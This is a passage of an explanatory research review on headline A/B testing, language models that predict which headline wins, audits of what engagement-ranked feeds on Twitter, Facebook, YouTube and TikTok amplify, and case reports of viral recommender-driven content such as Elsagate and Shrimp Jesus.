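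An editor would have been sensible to run the Yoko Ono headline, but a researcher can't assume that every winner was really the best. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median test had four packages and 201 clicks, or about 50 clicks per package. If four headlines with about 50 clicks each were equally good, the luckiest would typically look about 15% better than the average. Editors could also stop a test whenever they liked the result, which would have produced more false winners.

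### Could anyone have picked the winners?

Ye and colleagues gave undergraduates pairs of Upworthy headlines whose click-through rates clearly differed. The students chose the headline with more clicks 45.2% of the time in one survey and 51.6% in another. Ye and colleagues treat both results as no better than guessing, although 45.2% looks low for guessing in a survey with thousands of answers.

This is only a rough test of prediction. The students chose the headline they found more attractive, not the one they thought would win, and they were told there were no right answers. They also chose about a decade after the original readers did. Nobody has given the same pairs to experienced headline writers and paid them for correct predictions, and the archive doesn't record which headline Upworthy's editors expected to win.

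Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, ran a stricter test of whether language models can predict which headline gets more clicks. From each Upworthy experiment, they took the pair of headlines with the most clearly different click rates and the same image and opening text, leaving out the months with faulty randomization. Asked which headline a reader would click, a small model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs. After they trained the same model on click counts from tests before October 2014, it picked the winner in 86.5% of the later pairs, which it had not seen.

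Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable general-purpose model, scored 72.1% without this training. That is about three-fifths of the trained model's advantage over guessing, so much of what can be learned from the clicks can also be learned from general text, possibly including articles about Upworthy. Jung and An also let Opus reason for longer and vote five times on a smaller set of pairs, but this raised its score only to the level of a fairly simple classifier trained on the clicks, which scores about 75%. A trained model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2%.

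In a pair of headlines about Batman, "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" got a click-through rate of 0.27%, and "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" got 1.20%. Opus and the untrained small model both chose the first, and the trained model chose the second. A copywriter might say the second did better because it withholds the superhero's name, but that explanation is much easier to find once the result is known.

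Upworthy published its winning headlines, so the trained model might have memorised them. To check, Jung and An gave models the first half of each of 600 headlines and asked for the rest. The untrained model completed only 0.17% exactly, and it did no better with winners than with losers. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the gain from training.

Training helped less with other kinds of behaviour. It made models more accurate at predicting which short videos would get more likes per view, but no text-based model predicted watch time, which matters more for a feed, much better than chance. The best evidence that click data contain hidden information is therefore about whether people open a story, and may not apply to how long they stay.

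### Why the Chartbeat figures are lower

A larger study suggests that headline tests are much harder to predict. *Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) used data from Chartbeat, which sells publishers software for measuring audiences and testing headlines on their home pages. The study began with more than a million tests and kept 140,918 in English that had reached a clear result, from 293 websites. The median winner's click-through rate was 23% above the average for its test, which in a test of two headlines is about 1.6 times the loser's rate.

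Their statistical model picked the winner in 61% of two-headline tests, using each headline's words and meaning and the site it appeared on. The table shows this result beside the Upworthy results.

| Who or what chose | Headlines | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, choosing the more attractive one | Upworthy, clearly different pairs | 45% and 52% | 50% |
| Small language model, untrained | Upworthy, clearest pair in each test | 53.7% | 50% |
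| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same pairs | 72.1% | 50% |
| Small language model, trained on clicks | The same pairs | 86.5% | 50% |
| The same trained model | Upworthy, best headline in the whole test | 46.1% | About 25% |
| Statistical model | Chartbeat, tests with two headlines | 61% | 50% |

Much of the difference comes from which pairs the researchers chose. In the New York test, Jung and An's rule would select the first and third headlines, because they are furthest apart, and leave out the harder choice between the second and third. Their trained model picked the best headline from a whole test only 46.1% of the time. Ye and colleagues got almost the same result, 46.9%, with a different trained model.

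The publishers also differed. Upworthy had one house style and one kind of audience, while Chartbeat's customers included small and large sites covering many subjects. A model can learn the preferences of one audience more easily than those of 293. The Chartbeat study also used an older method that averaged the meanings of the words in a headline, which lost most of the information in the word order.

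Chance and circumstances limit how well anyone can predict which headline will win. When publishers repeated a test of two headlines, the same one won only 74% of the time. Hagar and colleagues treat that figure as a rough ceiling for prediction from text, but the ceiling could be higher. If the better headline wins any single test with probability q, two independent tests agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.74 when q is about 0.85. Someone who always knew the better headline could therefore be right about 85% of the time, though the tests that publishers chose to repeat may not be typical.

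### When software makes the choice itself

Chartbeat's software automated more of the selection than Upworthy's did. As differences emerged, it showed the better headlines to more readers, much like a bandit algorithm. A bandit can also start from a trained model's guesses instead of treating all headlines as equal, which helps most before many readers have clicked. When Ye and colleagues simulated this with Upworthy's data, it collected 8% to 9% more clicks than ordinary A/B testing when there were few readers to learn from, and 4% to 5% more when there were many.

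Choosing notifications is harder than choosing headlines, because the software sends them to the same person day after day. In 2020 Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described a bandit algorithm that chose among daily reminders people had written for Duolingo, the language app. It scored each reminder by how often learners finished a lesson within two hours of receiving it, compared with similar occasions when it had sent a different one. The occasions had to be similar because some reminders suit only some learners. A reminder about a streak, for example, makes no sense to someone who doesn't have one.

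The bandit also had to avoid repeating itself, so it lowered a message's score for any learner who had just seen it, then let the score recover over the following days. Compared with a strong alternative, the bandit increased the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. In an app with 10 million daily users, 0.5% is 50,000 people, so the gain is worth having, but it is smaller than one would expect from discovering a powerful new weakness in users. People also came up with the idea that a repeated message wears out. The software estimated which message worked best and when, and the gain alone doesn't show whether Duolingo's writers could have guessed this.

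### What the winning headlines had in common

The simplest way to study winning headlines is to count the words in them that appear on existing lists of positive and negative words. In 12,448 Upworthy tests, Robertson and colleagues found that each additional negative word raised the click-through rate of an average-length headline by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so a negative word would raise a rate of 1.39%, the average in these tests, to about 1.42%, or three more clicks per 10,000 impressions.

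Robertson and colleagues recorded their predictions before seeing the main data, and some were wrong. They expected words expressing anger, fear or sadness to increase clicks. Sadness did, but fear reduced clicks and anger made no clear difference. Headlines with moral words also got fewer clicks. The researchers suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people share a story in public than when they open one in private. That would help explain why angry posts can do well on feeds that promote posts with many replies, even though angry words do little for a headline.

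*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) and *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2024) also began largely with ideas from earlier research. This is a sound way to test which known ideas work, but it is unlikely to produce new ones.

Movva, Peng and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used software to propose the features instead. They turned each headline into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A network called a sparse autoencoder then re-expressed each list using only a few active units, which tends to make each unit stand for one recognisable idea. They selected the 20 units that best predicted which of two headlines got more clicks, and used a language model to describe, from examples, what activated each one. On about 4,400 pairs they had set aside, 15 of the 20 descriptions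 still predicted clicks.

In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) used language models in a similar way and tested a few of the resulting ideas on new data. Descriptions of physical reactions increased engagement, and a focus on positive human behaviour reduced it.

The table compares the main findings with older practice. The score, from Movva and colleagues, is roughly the win rate of headlines with the feature minus the win rate of those without it, so 0.16 means a difference of about 16 percentage points.

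| Feature of the headline | Score | Older example |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions photographs or images | +0.26 | The *Illustrated London News*, which sold itself on its pictures from 1842 |
| Someone surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 | The *Sun*'s moon hoax, 1835 |
| Discomfort or embarrassment | +0.16 | Listerine's advertisements about bad breath, 1920s |
| A woman and her personal journey | +0.14 | Newspaper serials about a heroine's troubles |
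| A response to offensive behaviour | +0.09 | Stead's exposé of child prostitution, 1885 |
| Physical reactions | Not scored | William Castle's offer to insure cinema audiences against dying of fright, 1958 |
| A direct question to the reader | −0.12 | "Do You Make These Mistakes in English?", a mail-order advertisement that ran for decades |
| Work that helps a community | −0.16 | The newsroom preference for bad news |

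Movva and colleagues describe some of their results as novel, and they are, compared with other academic studies, mostly of the same archive. All 15 features still helped to predict clicks after the researchers accounted for five that Batista and Ross had proposed. Several are also more specific than earlier findings. An editor can learn more from "discomfort or embarrassment" than from "negative words". But the comparison leaves out what newspapers and advertisers had been doing for a century. Caples's piano advertisement opened with people laughing at the man who sat down to play, so it used embarrassment, surprise and a physical reaction in two lines.

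The least familiar finding is that questions in headlines lose clicks. Advertisers used questions profitably, and the untrained small model wrongly favoured headlines with question marks. Opus correctly favoured headlines without questions but recovered less than half of the effect. Even this finding had earlier support, as Hagar and colleagues cite a 2017 study of e-mail newsletters in which headlines without questions did better. The finding helps editors avoid a mistake, but it isn't a new way to capture attention.

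It is easy to find precedents for descriptions this broad, but a more exact account of when surprise works might have no precedent. The older examples show that editors knew these appeals, but not that they knew how strong each one was or which would win a particular test.

Only some of the features carry over to other publishers. Surprise and negative wording were also associated with more clicks in the Chartbeat data, as were the words "this" and "here", which often point to something the headline leaves out. Readers also preferred simple writing, according to *Reading dies in complexity*. But longer headlines did better at Upworthy and slightly worse among Chartbeat's customers. The feature with the highest score in the table is a reference to pictures or videos. Such references increased engagement in one of the two settings Batista and Ross tested and reduced it in the other.

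Upworthy's click-through rates fell as the site got older, and Robertson and colleagues think this may be because readers got used to the headlines. Other publishers were copying the style by then, and in 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". Headlines that promise a fact and withhold it were an *inherited* technique, but testing helped make them far more common.

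### What the descriptions leave out

The familiar features explain only part of why headlines won. Movva and colleagues' 20 descriptions combined scored 0.69 at predicting the winner, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Luck accounts for some of the rest, but not all. On Jung and An's pairs, the simpler classifier, which represented each headline's overall meaning, was right about 75% of the time. The trained language model reached 86.5%, so it was evidently using something the simpler classifier did not capture.

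Jung and An checked how the model's choices related to seven surface features, such as question marks, digits and length. That is not enough to show what else the choices depended on. They could have depended on thousands of small facts about Upworthy's readers in 2014, such as which celebrities they liked and which causes they were tired of. An editor who knew those readers well might have known many of these facts. The choices could also have depended on a pattern of wording that works on people generally and that nobody has named.

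The trained model is therefore good evidence that records of past tests can contain information about which version will win that general-purpose models, and probably most people, lack. It is not yet evidence of a new technique, because nobody has turned that information into an instruction that works on other stories. One way to look for one would be to write new pairs of headlines that match on every feature in the table, have the model and experienced editors pick the winners, and test the pairs on readers of a different site. If the model still did well and the editors did not, its choices would be worth studying for a technique that tabloids and advertisers had missed.

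## Audits of what engagement ranking promotes

A user who sees a run of angry posts in a ranked feed can't tell whether the software chose them for their anger or everyone the user follows was angry that day. Researchers try to find out with an *audit*, which compares the user's ranked feed with a *baseline*, the posts the same user would have seen under some other rule. If anger is more common in the ranked feed, the ranking *amplifies* anger relative to that baseline.

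### Why the baseline matters

Two auditors can do their arithmetic correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same feed if they compare it with different baselines. Suppose a user follows a news agency that posts 40 times a day and 20 friends who each post once. If the feed showed the newest posts, the agency would supply two-thirds of them (40 of 60), but the ranked feed gives it two places in ten. An auditor who compares the ranked feed with the newest posts will report that the ranking suppresses news. An auditor who thinks each of the 21 accounts should get an equal share, about 5%, will report that the ranking gives news about four times its fair share.

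Most audits compare the ranked feed with the newest posts from accounts the user follows. This baseline is simple, some platforms offer it as an option, and it reflects whom the user chose to follow. But it isn't neutral, because it makes an account's visibility proportional to how often it posts, as *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) sets out in a model of such feeds. Auditors can also compare the ranked feed with everything that followed accounts posted, with the posts users say they want, or with the feed of a second account with the same history up to a certain point.

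### Anger on Twitter

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each user installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline and covered the screen so the user couldn't read them yet. The researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed at the same moment. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both lists. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. Some users took part several times, which produced 1,730 pairs of timelines in total.

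| What users reported | Newest tweets | Ranked tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The author was angry | 18% | 26% |
| The tweet made them angry | 15% | 20% |
| The author was happy | 52% | 53% |
| The author was angry (political tweets only) | 52% | 62% |
| The tweet was hostile to the author's opponents (political tweets only) | 37% | 44% |

The ranked timelines contained about as many political tweets as the others, so the ranking had mostly swapped calmer political tweets for angrier ones. The ranked tweets also left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Users felt slightly happier reading them, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that users would feel happier and less angry, reasoning that a company that tests for return visits would learn to favour pleasant tweets.

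For each tweet, users also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, which the researchers scored as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. Ranked tweets averaged 0.53 and the newest tweets 0.51. Among political tweets, the ranked ones averaged 0.47 and the newest 0.52. The finding that users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked is based on this small gap, and on balance users wanted to see even those tweets.

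The researchers then re-sorted each user's twenty or so tweets by these answers and kept the top ten. The new lists were less angry and less hostile, but nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users apparently like seeing their opponents attacked, even if that is bad for politics, so for them much of this hostility isn't an attention exploit.

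The audit also measured the combined effect of everything in Twitter's ranking, including any rules staff had added by hand. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had 151 tweets in the newest-first lists and 1,387 in the ranked ones, about 8% of the total. The newsletter Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. Reuters fell from 532 tweets to 14. So the audit is good evidence that Twitter's ranking promoted anger in early 2023, at least for this fairly young and left-leaning sample, but it can't show how much of the effect came from software learning what people respond to.

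### Facebook's angry face

In 2017, Facebook's ranking began to count each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, according to internal documents from Haugen that the Washington Post reported in 2021. A prediction that 2% of viewers would click the angry face on a post therefore added as much to its score as a prediction that 10% would like it. In 2018, Facebook reduced the angry face to four likes, and under that year's formula a substantial comment could be worth 30.

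Facebook originally gave hearts and angry faces the same weight, so it had not singled out anger. It had noticed that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. But one employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry faces were especially likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. In September 2020, the company cut the angry face's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

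The extra anger was *machine-surfaced*, but it fails the prediction test because an employee predicted the problem. Facebook later went further for political posts, removing all the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares, according to a 2021 document that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

### Audits with smaller or opposite results

An earlier audit, published in 2022 by Twitter staff and outside academics, used an experiment on about two million users. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), it found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it favoured extreme groups. The difference between parties appeared in six of seven countries. But *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) points out that the Twitter audit found no significant link between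 an individual politician's party and amplification.

More recent work on X found a similar tilt, but it was modest compared with the other changes. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts from the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred users. Conservative posts made up 34% of political posts in the ranked feed and 31% in the chronological one. From the chronological feed to the ranked one, the share of posts from news outlets fell from 27% to 11%, while the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52% and the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), other recent audits of X found that it amplified sources with low credibility.

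Some comparisons, however, found more low-quality content in chronological feeds than in ranked ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram users switched to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, users with the chronological feed saw abusive or nearly abusive tweets at a rate about 8% higher. The likely reason is that these companies' rankings also use quality scores. An audit may therefore find that a ranked feed doesn't amplify junk because the company is suppressing posts that its engagement predictions would have promoted.

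YouTube has the longest record of studies finding weak effects. Studies found that viewers mostly reached extremist channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although commentators in the late 2010s had often said that YouTube's recommendations led people to extremist videos step by step. In 2024 Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users and had them follow only YouTube's recommendations. The accounts ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had gone on to watch. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, published in 2025, reports three experiments in which people received either slanted or balanced recommendations about gun policy or the minimum wage. The effects on their attitudes were limited, though short experiments provide little evidence about the effects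 of years of viewing.

### Does hostility hold people?

Audits show what a ranking promotes, but not whether those posts keep people on the site. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were much more likely to share posts about political opponents, but sharing a post takes a second and may not lead to a longer session.

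Experiments that rerank people's feeds give better evidence. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. About a tenth of what participants saw was strongly hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. For one group, the extension pushed such posts far down the feed for a week, cutting exposure by 91%. Those users felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and less angry and sad while scrolling. Their likes, reposts and time on X did not fall significantly. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

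*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. For six months around the 2024 election, one group kept the usual ranking and the rest got one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked constructive posts higher and posts with insults or moral outrage lower, and another added news from credible sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how people felt about the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Time on each site changed by less than half a minute a day, and on X it went up. However, people reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added outside material.

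The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people could still see the usual feed on their phones. But if partisan hostility were unusually good at holding attention, diluting it for six months should have reduced use of the sites more than it did. Part of what the audits found may instead reflect a weakness in the ranking formulas. Insults get replies and angry-face reactions, which companies weighted heavily for years because they took them as signs of strong interest.

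### What users choose and creators supply

Audit results partly counter the common objection that ranking only reflects what users choose and what creators post. Milli's baseline tweets came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, so their choice of accounts can't explain the extra anger in the ranked tweets. Users might still prefer the angrier posts from those accounts, so it helped to ask them about each tweet.

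For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used software to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30 (1 would mean that the two lists of values were in the same order, and 0 that they were unrelated). For the values that the ranking promoted, the correlation was −0.15, so the ranking tended slightly to promote values people said they cared less about.

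The researchers think replies may be the cause. People mostly liked and reposted what fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with. Because X's formula gives replies so much weight, people who argue with strangers may be shown more posts they disagree with. This would mean the ranking does follow users' choices, but gives the most weight to those that least reflect their values. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The data on participants' own responses came from only 149 people, and about 7% of their 961 likes, reposts and replies were replies.

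There is also evidence of real demand for low-quality news. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed more than ten million posts on seven platforms. When the same user linked to both higher- and lower-quality news sites, the lower-quality links consistently drew more engagement. Comparing posts by the same user removes differences in fame and follower count, but the platforms' ranking algorithms may still have shown the lower-quality links to more people.

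Audits reveal less about how ranking affects what people write. Both of Milli's timelines drew on tweets that people had already written, so a shortage of calm tweets can't explain the difference between them. But some people may have learned to write angrily because the ranking rewarded it, and their tweets would appear in the chronological timeline too. Part of the 18% of tweets there that expressed anger could be a result of the ranking, in which case the audit understates its effect.

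### Old subjects

None of the kinds of content that engagement ranking promotes is new. New York's newspapers were selling outrage in the 1890s, and moral condemnation of a rival group is older. In 1523 Martin Luther and Philip Melanchthon published a pamphlet with a woodcut showing the papacy as a donkey-headed monster. In the 1930s the American priest Charles Coughlin denounced bankers, communists and eventually Jews in radio broadcasts to an audience of millions.

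The auditors asked about anger and hostility, which they already suspected, so they were unlikely to find anything else. Like Acerbi's coding of false news, this approach can miss techniques that nobody has named. One remedy would be to train a model to distinguish promoted posts from the baseline, control for every known category, and examine the posts it still classifies correctly.

### One item for one person

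The best candidate for something new is the ranked feed's ability to choose separately for each person, rather than any category of content. No editor could do this. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that Twitter users write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each. An editor who read one post a second without sleeping would need almost 13 years to get through a single day's posts, and would have to repeat the process for each reader.

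Matching videos to individual viewers lets a feed exploit weaknesses that were too rare for older media to use. Suppose a video grips only one person in 100,000, perhaps because it resembles something painful from that person's past. A newspaper editor would never have printed the equivalent, because it would have bored nearly every other reader. On a service with a billion users, the video would grip 10,000 people, and software can find many of them without anyone knowing why it works. If many such weaknesses exist, matching could hold people's attention with material that no tabloid would have tried.

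Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) audited TikTok with automated accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. Each account searched for one topic, watched 25 videos about it, then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed and watched only those on the topic. Sports betting made up 44.5% of the videos shown to the betting accounts, compared with 1.5% for accounts that skipped every video. The researchers then copied the accounts by replaying their recorded traffic to TikTok's servers, so that several accounts had the same history. Any later difference between the copies had to come from what they did next or from chance.

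In a test with cooking videos, these made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and under 5% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". To find that button, users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video. Across all three topics, some accounts that had been skipping videos began watching them again, and in 11 of 15 runs they got significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept skipping. After "Not Interested", this happened in 5 of 15 runs. Someone trying to give up betting who watches a few betting videos in a weak moment may therefore find the feed filling up with them again.

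This shows how quickly a feed follows an interest, but the accounts had already revealed theirs by searching for it. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test whether TikTok can find a weakness that a user has never revealed. Automated accounts have no such weaknesses, so a direct test would need real people. Researchers could take pairs of videos that the recommender predicts a particular user will watch for very different lengths of time, and ask the user and a close friend to guess which one the user will watch longer. If the recommender did much better than both, and the user later regretted the time spent watching, it would have found an exploit for that one person, even if neither video contained a new technique.

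Until someone runs such a test, there is a good case that matching only delivers old exploits more efficiently. Fortune-tellers and door-to-door salesmen have long adjusted their patter to the person in front of them, and casinos used loyalty cards to decide which gamblers to offer a steak dinner. Any shopkeeper could follow the instruction "show people more of whatever they lingered over last time." Use dropped sharply when TipTop removed personalization, but that doesn't settle the question, since the loss of ordinary good matches could explain the drop.

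The second view fits the present evidence better. In the audits, feeds followed interests that people had already shown and promoted the kinds of quarrels long familiar from tabloids. Automation could still do a lot of harm even if every appeal is old, because it has made it practical to give a billion people the kind of attention that a salesman could give to only one customer at a time.

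## Case reports of strange content that spread through recommenders

The content that people most often attribute to the algorithm itself is far stranger than the quarrels that audits found in ranked feeds. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* describes a short AI-generated video in which a bizarre creature in a shopping mall turns into a spider and then a nightmarish giraffe. The video had 362 million views by March 2025. It is hard to imagine anyone commissioning it, so genres like this are a reasonable place to look for techniques that came from machine optimization.

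### How creators and recommenders search together

Creators post videos, the recommender shows some of them to far more people than others, and creators then make more of whatever did well. Nobody directs the whole process. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) reviews mathematical models in which creators compete by designing their posts to win recommendations, so the ranking affects both what creators make and what viewers see.

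Copying can quickly turn a small advantage into a genre. Suppose 1% of posts have some odd feature, those posts get twice as many views as the rest, and creators copy each style in proportion to the views it got. The odds of a post having the feature then double each round, and after seven rounds 56% of posts have it. This happens even if the creators don't know why the feature gets more views, or if the extra views come from fake accounts.

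Creators also act on guesses about what recommenders favour. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which some creators changed what they made because they thought recommenders favoured provocative posts. If enough creators believe this, feeds will contain more provocation even if the ranking doesn't reward it. Generative AI makes guessing easier, and some platforms supply the tools. TikTok's Symphony Assistant, for example, writes and refines scripts, according to *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026).

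404 Media compares the mass posting of AI images and videos to a brute-force attack, in which a hacker tries every PIN from 0000 upwards. Finding a post that spreads is easier than finding a PIN, because someone whose post gets 700 likes knows to try something similar, while a hacker can't learn from a wrong PIN how close it was.

### Surprise eggs

In a surprise-egg video, someone opens one egg after another to show the toy inside. DisneyCollectorBR, which Tubefilter (2025) calls YouTube's biggest toy unboxing channel, was an early success. Its makers and their imitators could see which videos drew the most views. YouTube (2023) reported more than 25 billion views in the first eleven months of 2023 for videos with "unboxing" in the title. That figure includes videos of adults unpacking phones and stationery, so it doesn't measure how much time small children spent watching surprise-egg videos.

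Confectioners were selling the same suspense long before the videos. The American snack Cracker Jack had a prize in every box from 1912, and the first Kinder Surprise eggs went on sale at Easter 1974, according to Goethe-Institut's *Kinder Surprise The Big Shake-Up*. Television game shows such as *Let's Make a Deal*, which began in 1963, had also let viewers watch a stranger find out what was inside. Toy companies later copied the videos. Quartz's *The world of kids on YouTube is wild, weird* describes L.O.L. Surprise! dolls, whose packaging told children to "Unbox Me!"

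After 2017, YouTube policed children's videos more heavily, and Disney began restricting the use of its characters on unboxing and role-play channels. Unboxing was still popular six years later, which suggests that its appeal didn't depend on Disney characters or lax rules.

### Elsagate

The harsher policing was a response to videos that showed Elsa from *Frozen*, Spider-Man and other popular characters in disturbing scenes. *Combating the Elsagate phenomenon* (2019) lists characters hurting each other, stealing alcohol and drinking from toilets, and dates the first such channels to 2014. Tens of thousands of people joined a Reddit forum to discuss the videos. One tempting explanation was that such scenes hold toddlers' attention and that YouTube's software had come to recommend them for that reason.

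The best figures come from *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019), which compared disturbing Elsagate-related videos with harmless ones featuring similar characters and found that the harmless ones had substantially more views. The thumbnails of both kinds showed similar cartoon characters, so children may have clicked on the disturbing videos because they looked like the harmless ones. The disturbing videos also had a higher proportion of likes. Toddlers seldom press "like", and the researchers took the higher proportion as a sign that someone was manipulating the ranking.

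This is inconclusive, because a view count doesn't show how long a child kept watching, and the disturbing videos may have come from smaller channels. Frightening entertainment for children is old. In the German picture book *Struwwelpeter* (1845), a tailor cuts off the thumbs of a boy who sucks them. But nobody has established who made most of the Elsagate videos or which metrics they were responding to.

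YouTube had deleted few of the disturbing videos when the researchers checked. In March 2026, it updated its advertising guidelines to deny revenue to shocking or disgusting videos that show young-looking characters, human or not, in distress.

### The SpaghettiO pie

In 2021 a video of a woman making a pie out of SpaghettiOs, a tinned pasta, appalled many people. Eater's *Your Least Favorite Gross Viral Food* (2021) identified her as Janelle Flom, one of dozens of people in a Facebook video network run by a magician, Rick Lax. Other videos of this kind showed people making ice cream in a toilet and macaroni cheese directly on a kitchen counter.

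Lax knew he was trying to increase watch time, which he recommends aiming for in Tubular Labs' *How Rick Lax Magically Pulls in Millions of Facebook Views*. Facebook had told creators that they had about three seconds to hook a viewer, and Lax advised starting in the middle of the action in the first second. He denied that the food videos were meant to be disgusting, according to Know Your Meme's *Spaghetti 'Life Hack', Like Many Recent Food 'Life Hacks'*. They may have been magic acts with food, in which the audience waits to see how the trick ends.

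Facebook's payments also encouraged creators to draw out their recipe videos. From 2018 the company let them earn money from advertisements inside videos that lasted at least three minutes. It cut the minimum to one minute in March 2021, but we can't tell whether the recipes got shorter without counts of the videos before and after.

The videos also had a respectable predecessor in Tasty, whose quick recipe clips had filled Facebook a few years earlier. SBS's *Why these recipe videos are taking over your Facebook wall* describes the clips as mesmerising and the anguished comments under a vegetable dip recipe as enjoyable to read. A professional showman supplied the method for the later videos, though Facebook's software may have rewarded worse recipes because more people argued about them.

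### Shrimp Jesus

In early 2024, Facebook users began to notice AI-generated pictures of Jesus with a body made of shrimp. Business Insider's *Garbage AI posts like Shrimp Jesus are destroying Facebook* also describes a picture of flight attendants kneeling around a crucifix by a pool. The best study, and the source of most of the timeline, is DiResta and Goldstein's *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (2024), which examined 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images.

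| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–June 2021 | Posts recommended from accounts that users had no connection with make up 8% of views in the Facebook feed |
| June 2022 | A journalist reports an internal memo about showing more of these posts to compete with TikTok |
| July–September 2023 | Their share reaches 24%, and an AI picture of a kitchen gets 40 million views |
| 29 December 2023 | A touring band's page, with about 9,400 followers, becomes "Life Nature" and begins posting AI images |
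| 31 December 2023 – 6 January 2024 | "Life Nature" gains 328,900 followers |
| April 2024 | Meta says it has acted against inauthentic pages and demoted the clickbait sites they linked to |
| May 2024 | Meta's target date for labelling AI images that it can detect |
| August 2024 | 404 Media reports on tutorials that teach people to earn money from such images |
| March 2025 | The shape-shifting creature in the mall reaches 362 million views |

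The page behind Shrimp Jesus had previously posted clickbait links, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook*. The Conversation's *From shrimp Jesus to fake self-portraits* explains that some established spammers got more engagement after they switched from links to AI images, and that they then put the link in a comment. They also posted dozens of images a day, in line with Meta's advice to post often.

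DiResta and Goldstein found that pages posted similar pictures in batches, with a few dozen snow carvings followed by a few dozen watermelon carvings and then a few dozen wood carvings. The makers seem to have tried a subject, watched the response and moved on, but leaving an image generator on the same prompt would also produce a batch of similar pictures.

Makers were at least watching likes and earnings. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* describes a Hindi-language tutorial in which Gyan Abhishek shows an AI picture of a starving old man covered in bugs, then a similar one that had got 700 likes within hours. He guessed that the second picture had earned $100, though the rate he quoted, $100 per 1,000 likes, would make it $70. Futurism reports another YouTuber's estimate of $3 to $10 per 1,000 likes, which would be about $2 to $7 for the same picture. Either amount could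 be worthwhile for someone who posts dozens of pictures a day.

Abhishek said such pictures succeeded because Indian audiences are very emotional. He ran a page of houses shaped like roosters and giraffes on the principle that unusual things get more engagement. Charities have long used pictures of starving people to raise money, and in 1842 the American showman P. T. Barnum exhibited a "mermaid" that someone had made from a monkey and a fish. So Abhishek could roughly predict what would work, though perhaps not the success of the shrimp pictures.

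StartWebTools' *What Is AI Slop*, a weak second-hand source, reports that creators in Kenya asked ChatGPT for ten ideas for pictures of Jesus that would do well on Facebook, then gave the answers to an image generator. If that is right, software would have done much of the work of both proposing the pictures and, through Facebook's ranking, selecting among them.

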